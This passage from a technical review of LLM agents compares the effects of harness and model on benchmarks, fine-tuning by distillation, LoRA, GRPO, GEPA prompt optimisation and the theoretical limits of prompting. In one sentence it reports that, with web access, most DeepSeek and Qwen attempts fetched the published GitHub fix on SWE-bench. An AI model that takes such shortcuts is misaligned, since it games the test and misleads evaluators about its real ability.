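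### How much the harness changes a current model's score

By 2025 researchers had begun to test many combinations of models and harnesses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. They found that earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. Most published comparisons of models as agents had therefore changed both the model and the harness.

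Changing the harness had large effects, even with the same model. On a benchmark for reproducing scientific papers, a harness built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 same-model comparisons. On a set of software bugs, the specialised harness won 11 of 12. The better harness also depended on the model. On live websites, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

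Studies from 2026 mostly find that the model matters more. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports in which an agent succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. He treats the ability of an agent as a sum,

$$\theta = \mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta,$$

where $\mu_m$ belongs to the model, $\gamma_s$ to the scaffold and $\delta$ to that particular pairing (along with anything else peculiar to the run). He then did the same for Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks take place on a command line. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares the best and worst models, and the best and worst harnesses, across many benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) crosses three models with three harnesses on harder programming tasks.

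| Study | Combinations | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 10 models, 10 harnesses | 81% of variance in ability | 14%, and 5% for the pairing |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 143 runs | 88% of variance in ability | 8%, and 4% for the pairing |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 models, 4 harnesses | 0.451 between best and worst | 0.087 between best and worst |
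| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 models, 3 harnesses | 2.7% of variance in outcomes | 0.3% |

The shares in the last row look small because that row splits up the variance in individual successes and failures, and 32% of that variance comes from differences in task difficulty. The model's share is still about nine times the harness's, similar to the ratio in the other rows.

The first row uses only 35 of Bulut's 166 runs. In the full set, 93 of the 111 models appear in just one scaffold, so the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's for those models, and the scaffold's apparent share rises to 38%. The 81% is also imprecise, with an interval from 54% to 93%. Bulut also predicted the results of 36 held-out runs, each pairing a model and a scaffold that appeared separately in the other runs but never together. These predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Simply averaging the same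 model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the scaffold did not improve the predictions.

The variance shares come from SWE-bench results dated October 2023 to September 2026. Models improved so much over those three years that almost any other factor's share would look small by comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues instead that the harness is the "binding constraint" on long tasks, because it catches errors and keeps the agent on course. But the paper limits this claim to comparable frontier models, and concedes that it has no clean test of which models are comparable, since leaderboard positions themselves depend on the harness. The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because among models of nearly equal ability, the model can't explain much of the difference in results, so the harness and luck must explain the rest.

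Luck accounts for a large part of the score differences between harnesses. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points, more than many advertised gains from a new harness. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add file and search tools, long system prompts and automatic condensing of the history. They ran all the models offline because, in early trials with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

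On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Each harness scored highest with some models, and none led overall. On a larger set of tasks, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averaged 0.2 points over four models. The harness did affect cost, which varied by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

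These results are also the best evidence here that the model limits what a harness can achieve. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every harness, while none of the other six models solved more than 27 in any of them. Another harness might still lift one of those six to 36, but with three mature harnesses of very different designs, they all fell at least nine tasks short.

A model can still fit poorly with a harness, sometimes for a simple reason. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse with OpenCode on the larger set, apparently because some of its replies hit the output limit and OpenCode doesn't continue a truncated reply. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but less than 2 points better on the larger set. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software projects, reports that most models do better with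 the OpenHands harness, which takes one clearly specified tool call per turn. But GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus do better with Terminus 2, which requires several commands in one structured reply.

Stronger models may be less sensitive to the choice of harness, but the evidence is mixed. In *RoadmapBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% with one harness and 32.2% with the other, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models with each of seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When a score of 0.8 counted as a pass, better models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). When only full marks counted, the relation disappeared (+0.16).

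Outside programming, the harness may matter more. *OfficePrism* (2026), which tests office work in business software, reports scores for ten models in five harnesses. A model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differ by a median of 8.6 points and by as much as 15.4. Some of that difference is chance, since the best and worst of five scores would differ even if the harnesses were identical.

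A broken harness, however, can greatly lower an agent's score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness, using the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Harnesses seem to differ little once they are all competent, and the specialised harnesses that did so well in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* were compared with a newly written general-purpose one.

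### Backbones that are already trained as agents

In 2023, prompted agents usually ran on models with little or no training on agent tasks. Since about 2025, developers have trained general-purpose models on these tasks on a large scale.

The technical reports of open-weight models describe this training in some detail. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It had models attempt tasks with these tools and simulated users, used another model to filter out the failures, and trained Kimi K2 on the remaining trajectories. It then applied reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes reinforcement learning on about 85,000 agent tasks in more than 1,800 environments, including software repair and web search. These are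 the same kinds of instruction and reinforcement fine-tuning that agent researchers do, but on a far larger scale.

A builder who writes a prompt for such a model is therefore prompting a fine-tuned agent. This probably explains why mini-SWE-agent, with one tool and hardly any instructions, performs about as well as two elaborate commercial products. The model can already explore a code repository, run the tests and try again.

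Depending on the backbone now partly means depending on its maker's agent training, so a large model effect in 2026 is not evidence that agent training is unimportant, and may be evidence that it matters. This training can also make a model fit some harnesses poorly. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models fine-tuned on trajectories from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while their base models varied far less. So a prompted agent can depend on a particular harness because of training its builder never saw.

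GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in both general ability and agent training, as do Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, so none of the model swaps above can separate the effect of general ability from that of agent training. Separating them requires comparing the same model before and after agent training.

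## How fine-tuned agents are made, and what training adds on the same model

Many comparisons of prompting with training also change the backbone. On ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues compared prompted PaLM-540B with BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories per task type. PaLM completed up to 71% of tasks and BUTLER completed 37%. But BUTLER wasn't built on PaLM or a similar model, so the backbone could explain the gap as easily as the method could. Measuring what training adds requires testing the same model before and after training.

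### Making the training data

Most fine-tuned agents are trained on a prompted agent's successful trajectories, as FireAct's were. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe each stage of this distillation in detail in *AgentTuning*. They created the AgentLM models by training the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 on trajectories from six environments, including ALFWorld, an online shop, databases and a Linux command line.

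Four of the environments came with training tasks that the pipeline could use to produce trajectories. For the Linux command line, Zeng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to invent tasks, each with a reference solution and a script for checking answers, and a second copy of GPT-4 then attempted them. For some of the database tasks, they took a question and its correct query from an existing dataset and ran the query. GPT-4 then filled in the thoughts that might have led to the query, so some of the reasoning in the training data comes from a model that already had the answer.

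For the rest, GPT-4 attempted each task with one worked example in its prompt, writing a thought before every action as in ReAct. Each attempt received a reward between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues kept only attempts with a reward of 1, except in a difficult web-navigation environment, where they accepted rewards of at least two thirds. They started with 35,341 task instructions and ended with 1,866 trajectories, about 5% as many.

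Filtering improved the model's performance even though it discarded so much data. On the six training environments, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.96 after training on the filtered trajectories and 1.34 after training on unfiltered ones. (As in *AgentBench*, the scale sets the average model at 1.) The filter is still crude, because it is based only on how an attempt ended. When Yao and colleagues checked a sample of ReAct's correct answers on HotpotQA, they found made-up facts or reasoning in 6% of them, and a filter on final answers would keep all of those. Filtering also skews the data towards easy tasks, since a task that GPT-4 never solves contributes no training data.

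The last step is to convert all the data to one format. Chen and colleagues used ReAct's sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, which let them mix several prompting methods in one training set. They turned each chain-of-thought answer into a trajectory with one long thought and one action that gives the answer.

### What the model learns to predict

A finished trajectory is a string of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, and only some of them are the agent's own. The usual loss therefore includes a mask $m_j$, which is 1 for tokens in thoughts and actions and 0 for everything else:

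$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j \log P_\theta(w_j \mid w_{<j}).$$

In the spray-bottle errand, the loss includes "go to cabinet 2" but not the game's reply that cabinet 2 is closed. The reply is still part of the model's input, $w_{<j}$, for every later token. The model isn't trained to predict the reply, and it won't need to when a real environment supplies the replies.

Zeng and colleagues used this mask, while Yao and colleagues trained PaLM to predict the observations too. The choice may not matter much. Chen and colleagues tried both with ReAct trajectories, and the mask changed one model's HotpotQA score from 26.2% to 26.0% and another's from 34.4% to 34.6%. With other data mixtures, the mask sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

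Training on agent data alone can damage a model. Zeng and colleagues therefore mixed their trajectories with ordinary conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, using the loss

$$J(\theta) = -\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{agent}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] - (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{general}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The paper prints the loss formula without its minus signs, and minimizing it as printed would make the model worse at both agent and general tasks. The weight $\eta$ is the share of agent data. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the smallest model and chose 0.2, so four fifths of the training data was non-agent data.

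| Model and training data | Six training environments | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, agent data only | 1.34 | 0.22 |
| 7B, general data only | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 7B, mixture | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 70B, agent data only | 2.47 | 0.83 |
| 70B, general data only | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 70B, mixture | 2.55 | 0.96 |

The general tests cover school and university knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation. Llama 2 7B scored 0.63 on them before any of this training, so training on agent data alone reduced its general score by about two thirds. The mixture avoided that loss and also beat pure agent data in the training environments, presumably because an agent still has to read instructions and reason. Training on agent data alone harmed the 70-billion-parameter model much less. In environments outside the training set, agent data alone did worse than the mixture at every model size. However, Zeng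 and colleagues chose $\eta$ by its results in those same environments, so their scores there are slightly inflated.

### Training a few weights instead of all of them

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many builders use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape:

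$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

The rank $r$ is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. With $r = 32$, $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000, one sixty-fourth as many. The builder can store this addition separately and swap it for another when the agent's task changes.

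Chen and colleagues compared LoRA with full training on Llama-2-7B. LoRA ran on a single gaming graphics card and produced a 38-megabyte file, while full training needed four data-centre chips and produced 14 gigabytes. Full training scored 30.2% on HotpotQA, compared with 26.2% for LoRA. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, found that LoRA scored higher than full training on the newer Qwen3 models, and suggest that LoRA better preserves agent behaviour the model already has. Both results could be right, because Llama 2 had very little agent behaviour to lose when full training changed all of its weights.

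### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and GRPO rates each attempt against its group. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, who train with a related algorithm called CISPO that uses the same kind of rating, give this rating, called the advantage, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

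where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the agent tries an ALFWorld errand eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

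If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reward alone therefore can't easily improve a backbone that is below the minimum capability for a task. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on a path-finding puzzle that it almost never solved, and its score stayed near zero for roughly 250 steps. Imitation avoids this problem because the successful attempts come from a stronger model. Imitation may also work better for routine tool use. Laskar and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the kind of data each had trained on. Imitation with LoRA beat both GRPO and imitation followed by GRPO in 15 of 18 settings.

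### The same model before and after training

The earliest same-backbone comparison is a small experiment in *ReAct*. Yao and colleagues trained PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B on 3,000 trajectories in which prompted PaLM-540B had answered a HotpotQA question correctly. They did the same for three simpler methods: answering directly, answering after a chain of thought, and acting without thoughts.

With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on both small models, 8B and 62B, which struggled to learn to combine reasoning and acting from six examples. After fine-tuning, it was the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8B model beat all four prompted methods on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat all four on PaLM-540B, which had generated the training data. A fine-tuned model can outperform the larger model that taught it partly because it trains only on the larger model's successes.

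Training did much less for the models that answered directly or with a chain of thought, and their scores soon began to fall as training continued. Yao and colleagues think those models were memorising facts, some of them false, while the others were learning how to look things up. That is a good argument for training on actions, and it means that how much a model gains from 3,000 examples depends heavily on what the examples show.

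Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with more backbones, 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories and a Google search tool. Each score is the percentage of 500 HotpotQA questions for which the agent's answer exactly matched the reference.

| Backbone | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 | 11.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.4 | 27.8 | 10.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 20.8 | 29.0 | 8.2 |
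| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 | 13.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 | 7.8 |

Every model improved by much more than the standard error of about two points on each score, but part of the gain may come from better-phrased answers. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong words, and Yao and colleagues had attributed 29% of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA to this. Training on 500 examples of properly phrased answers would reduce these failures even if the model searched no better.

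None of the fine-tuned models matched prompted GPT-4, which scored 42.0% with ReAct and 45.0% with a chain of thought and no tools. However, GPT-4 with ReAct beat fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by only 2.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the order of the backbones. CodeLlama-34B drops back, but the other five keep their relative order. Moving from Llama-2-7B to GPT-3.5 adds 16.6 points with prompting and 13.0 with fine-tuning. Splitting the interaction equally, as with Chameleon, attributes 14.8 points of the total difference to the model and 9.6 to the training. Fine-tuned agents therefore depend on their backbones too, and the criticism in *Hephaestus* applies to them as well as to prompted agents. The backbone also affects how much training data is needed. GPT-3.5 reached about 35% with only 100 trajectories, whereas the Llama models couldn't learn even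 the ReAct format from 200.

In *AgentTuning*, the backbone mattered more after training. Before training, the three Llama 2 models scored almost the same on the six training environments (0.19, 0.20 and 0.27, from smallest to largest) because none of them could do much. After training they scored 1.96, 2.11 and 2.55, compared with 2.75 for GPT-4. The untrained models mostly repeated themselves or named invalid actions, and training removed many of those errors. Whether it gave them new abilities or drew out existing ones is a separate question. ALFWorld was an exception. The smallest model went from 2% to 84% there and the largest from 6% to 86%, both above GPT-4's 78%, so a narrow, repetitive environment seems to need little from the backbone once training has covered it.

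Training can also make an agent worse at a task it trained on. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on ReAct trajectories from three datasets, it scored 55.5% on one of them, a set of yes-or-no questions called StrategyQA, while the prompted agent scored 61.0%. Adding chain-of-thought trajectories to the training data raised its StrategyQA score to 72.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 did best when it answered without tools or fine-tuning (68.6%, against 65.8% for the best fine-tuned agent). Adding chain-of-thought data helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but hurt CodeLlama, so the best mixture of methods also varied by model.

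### Faulty searches and the cost of a trial

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with a search tool that, half the time, returned either "None" or a random result from another search.

| Search tool | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 31.4% | 39.2% |
| Returns "None" half the time | 20.8% | 33.6% |
| Returns a random result half the time | 22.6% | 37.2% |

The prompted agent lost about a third of its score in the worse case, and the fine-tuned one about a seventh. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 trajectories already contained useless search results and sensible reactions to them. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model may have answered from memory more readily. A builder who expects a faulty tool can add an exemplar or an instruction about failed searches to the prompt, so this gap may not be hard to narrow.

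Fine-tuning made each trial faster, at 2.7 seconds instead of 9.0, because the model no longer had to read the exemplars at every step. The saving in money was small. OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which ate up most of the benefit of a shorter prompt, and the cost per trial fell only from \$0.0026 to \$0.0022. If training costs $F$, the number of trials needed to repay it is

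$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{prompted}} - c_{\text{fine-tuned}}} = \frac{100}{0.0026 - 0.0022} = 250{,}000$$

for a bill of \$100. Because the two prices are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 200,000 to 333,000. Chen and colleagues paid only about \$10 per training run, which 25,000 trials would repay, but a real bill would also cover the GPT-4 trajectories, failed training runs and somebody's time. The builder also pays again whenever a better backbone comes out. For most small projects in 2023, speed and accuracy were therefore better reasons to fine-tune than the price of a trial.

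The saving grows with the length of the prompt that training replaces. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), agents that stored what they learned in their weights read 63% fewer input tokens on writing tasks and 88% fewer on data visualisation than agents that kept it in the context.

### Better prompts instead of training

All the prompted agents in these comparisons used a few exemplars that nobody had tried hard to improve. A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for a better prompt by testing candidates on training tasks, which gives prompting something like its own training stage. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present the best-known recent optimiser in *GEPA*, and claim in the subtitle that it can outperform reinforcement learning.

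GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which at first holds only a simple starting prompt. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool and runs it on a small batch of tasks.
2. It collects the full text of those attempts, the scores, and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the search missed.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
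4. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite from those with the best score on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on many. The simpler rule of always rewriting the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck. On four tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the simpler rule gained 6 points over the starting prompt, while GEPA's rule gained 12.

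One starting prompt contained only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first search. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. Under the new prompt, the model should use the second search to look for documents the first one missed, and should avoid paraphrasing the question. In one example from the prompt, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

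Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (keeping private details out of requests) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
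| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA leads GRPO by about 6 points on average, but nearly all of that comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve repeated searching. Over the other four tasks, the average lead is less than a point, and GRPO is clearly ahead on AIME. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts, which is low for reinforcement learning, so a better-tuned run might have closed some of the gap. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for the main comparison and report a similar result with full training.

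The paper's claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO refers to IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Counting all its attempts, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer. That is still a large reduction, and it makes sense because GEPA gets much more information from each attempt. GRPO receives one number, while GEPA's language model can read, for example, that the agent searched for the parish instead of the region.

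### Replies to GEPA

Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's lead author, took a more modest view a year later. They write that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from updating weights, and propose alternating the two. Every six weight updates, GEPA produces new prompts for the current model, and reinforcement learning then trains the model with those prompts. They fitted curves to the scores to estimate where each method would level off. The estimates for the combination and for reinforcement learning alone were 47.4% and 43.0% on predicting the output of code, 49.2% and 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% and 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer.

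They also tested the trained weights and the evolved prompt separately. On the hard HoVer questions, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the evolved prompt with the original weights scored 10.6%, and both together scored 21.2%. On mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the weights. The weights and prompt were trained together, so these results don't fairly show what either method can do alone. But the pattern matches GEPA's own results, where the prompt helped most with searching and GRPO did best on the hardest mathematics.

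Other papers from 2026 raise practical doubts about GEPA. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs limited to 250 model calls returned the starting prompt unchanged, though only 5% did with 1,000 calls. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a plain ReAct agent that edits prompts and is competitive with GEPA using 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer attempts. On four business tasks with tools and several turns of conversation, the agent beat GEPA on three and lost on one.

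Some of the gains can also come from formatting answers the way a test expects. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%, and attributes much of the increase to rules about format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. The same doubt applies to FireAct's exact-match scores.

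It isn't clear how well an optimised prompt carries over to another model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt that GEPA had optimised on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than a hand-written one. A good prompt also doesn't make up for a weak backbone. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checking, GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5, but it still fell short of frontier models running the default prompt.

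### What a fair comparison has to equalise

The comparisons so far gave the two methods very different resources.

| Comparison | What prompting had | What training had |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, HotpotQA | 6 exemplars | 3,000 trajectories from PaLM-540B |
| Chen and colleagues, HotpotQA | A few exemplars | 500 trajectories from GPT-4 |
| Zeng and colleagues, six environments | At most 3 exemplars | 1,866 trajectories, mostly from GPT-4, and general conversations |
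| Agrawal and colleagues, six tasks | 1,839 to 7,051 attempts, with written feedback | 24,000 attempts, with one score each |

Examples are the most obvious thing to equalise. If the fine-tuned agent learns from 500 trajectories, the prompted agent should have access to the same 500, whether it reads them directly, retrieves the relevant ones or uses a summary. Many current models could fit a good share of them in one prompt, which was impossible with the short contexts of 2023. Both agents should also get the same feedback. A builder who can write a useful error message for GEPA could also use it to produce better training data.

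Methods given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of compute. Agrawal and colleagues count a rollout as one run of the system plus its scoring. This leaves out the calls in which a model rewrites the prompt and the considerable compute used to update weights. For distillation, the compute total should also include every failed attempt by the teacher.

Tuning effort is harder to measure but may matter as much. Zeng and colleagues tried a range of data mixtures before choosing one, while Yao and colleagues deliberately did not select their exemplars, even though the choice of exemplars changed their ALFWorld results by 23 points. Each method should get the same number of tries, on tasks that are not in the final test. One lucky search can look like a real improvement, so *Beyond Prompts* (2026) recommends checking whether a gain recurs when the whole search is repeated,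 and what budget is needed to get it reliably.

Finally, the finished agents should cost about the same to run, or the report should give both cost and score. A long prompt adds to the cost of every call, while training is paid for once, so an agent that runs ten million times could reasonably call for a different method than one that runs a hundred times, even if both methods scored the same.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this standard. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments: fixing bugs in one code repository, managing files through an app, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries for one database. The agent attempted each task 16 times. These attempts counted towards its score, and it could learn from them only afterwards. Some versions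 kept past attempts in the context, others used them to update a LoRA adapter, and others did both. All versions used the same model, task order and source of feedback.

Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Keeping past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method, and adding GRPO raised it to 51.6%. With past attempts in context, the agent spent less time looking things up but often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. Adding GRPO partly restored both steps.

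The test suits prompting in one respect, because each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, which is very little for reinforcement learning. The agents with past attempts in their context also had to process much more text on every call. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite another experiment, on following adversarial instructions, in which updating the weights worked better than using the context. But for an agent that has to learn a single code repository or database from a few dozen tasks, their results favour putting the experience in the prompt before trying training.

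## New knowledge: what a prompt can add and what training can add

The agent that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested clearly benefited from having past attempts in its prompt. Whether it gained "new knowledge" depends on the definition, and people who write about agents use the term in at least four ways.

New knowledge can be a fact, such as that cabinet 2 contains a spray bottle. It can be a description of a tool, which gives a function's purpose and arguments. It can also be a procedure, a series of steps that leads to a result, such as rinsing the lettuce at the sink before putting it on the table. In the most demanding sense, it is a new ability, something the model could not do before under any prompt. New abilities are very hard to prove because nobody can try every prompt.

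### The argument that prompting adds nothing

Jiang and colleagues caption a diagram of training methods with the statement that prompting alone fails to introduce "new knowledge and capabilities". They don't give an argument for this, but something like the following seems to lie behind it:

1. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. An agent can use only the knowledge in its weights.
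3. So prompting gives an agent no new knowledge that it can use.

An agent can use what it reads, such as a Wikipedia article, as well as what is in its weights. Jiang and colleagues' formula for how an agent plans includes the prompt's demonstrations and API definitions. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of functions that one program offers to others.) Voyager's stored skills are a stronger example because nobody wrote them in advance.

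An agent that looks up a fact every time can do the same job as one that remembers it, apart from the extra reading. It loses the information once the text leaves its prompt, so it doesn't know the fact if knowing means retaining it, but that is not much of a criticism when the agent can still do the job.

An agent can use a text only as far as its weights allow it to interpret and apply that text. Using facts and tool descriptions takes fairly little ability, but following a procedure takes more because the model has to carry out every step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 10-step procedure in 90% of attempts and a 200-step procedure in only 13%. Whether a prompt could ever supply a new ability is less clear, and theoretical results seem to support both answers.

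### What a prompt can do to a fixed model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. At each position in a text, an attention layer assigns a weight to each position so far and combines their information in those proportions. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out how this changes when a prompt or prefix comes before the input.

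They analysed prefix-tuning, a more powerful relative of prompting. It places trained vectors (lists of numbers) rather than words ahead of the input, and does so at every layer. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any text prompt, so the limits of prefixes also apply to prompts.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ of the input. Adding a prefix of one vector $s$ at position 0 changes it to

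$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0}).$$

The prefix takes a share $A'_{i0}$ of the attention and shrinks all the rest by the same factor. If a word gave 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, and the prefix takes half, the new figures are 30% and 10%. The ratio is still three to one. The layer's output at that position changes from $t_i$ to

$$t'_i = A'_{i0}\,W_V s + (1 - A'_{i0})\,t_i,$$

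where $W_V$ is one of the layer's weight matrices. So the prefix mixes the old output with a vector that doesn't depend on the input. Fine-tuning can change the attention pattern itself.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers they trained from scratch. One learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. A second transformer had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number and adding two. It picked a task at random when nothing indicated which one to do, but adding a prefix made it do any chosen task with at least 90% accuracy.

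Petrov and colleagues also trained a 40-layer network on the same four tasks. With a trained prefix, it could sort the numbers and then add one, a combination that wasn't among those tasks, with 93% accuracy. But no prefix they trained got it to replace each number with the count of its occurrences (1% accuracy), although a two-layer transformer can do this exactly. They conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine existing skills but can't teach a completely new skill.

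The formulas above describe a single layer. In a deeper network, a prefix also changes the attention in later layers, though less freely than fine-tuning can, so the conclusion for deep networks rests partly on experiments. It is also hard to say what would be completely new to a commercial model, because its training data includes sorting in both directions and much else.

A model's training can also limit prompts in less obvious ways. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict the flips of coins with every possible bias, and reports that no prompt can adapt it optimally to a mixture of just two coins. Sample flips in the prompt narrow the network's predictions towards one bias but can't split them between two, whereas changing the weights allows more flexibility.

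Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that it can produce any computation that a computer can carry out. Writing $\Gamma$ for a transformer, $\varphi$ for a computable function and $\pi_\varphi$ for a prompt, their theorem has the form

$$\exists\,\Gamma \;\; \forall\,\varphi \;\; \exists\,\pi_\varphi : \;\; \Gamma \text{ computes } \varphi(x) \text{ from } \pi_\varphi \text{ and } x, \text{ for every input } x.$$

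The proof constructs the transformer by hand. The prompt is a program in a very simple language, with instructions such as "move one cell left", "write 1" and "if this cell is 0, jump to instruction 12". The transformer runs the program and records each step in a chain of thought. It needs the chain of thought because transformers that answer immediately can't even determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

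The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Qiu and colleagues choose weights that can run any program, so the prompt only has to supply the program. Petrov and colleagues start from weights fixed by pre-training, and their networks have to produce the answer directly. Together, the results suggest that a prompt can supply almost any procedure to a model that reliably follows instructions, but that the ability to follow instructions has to come from training. Real models do follow written procedures, but their errors build up over long ones.

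### Why the right prompt may be impossible to find

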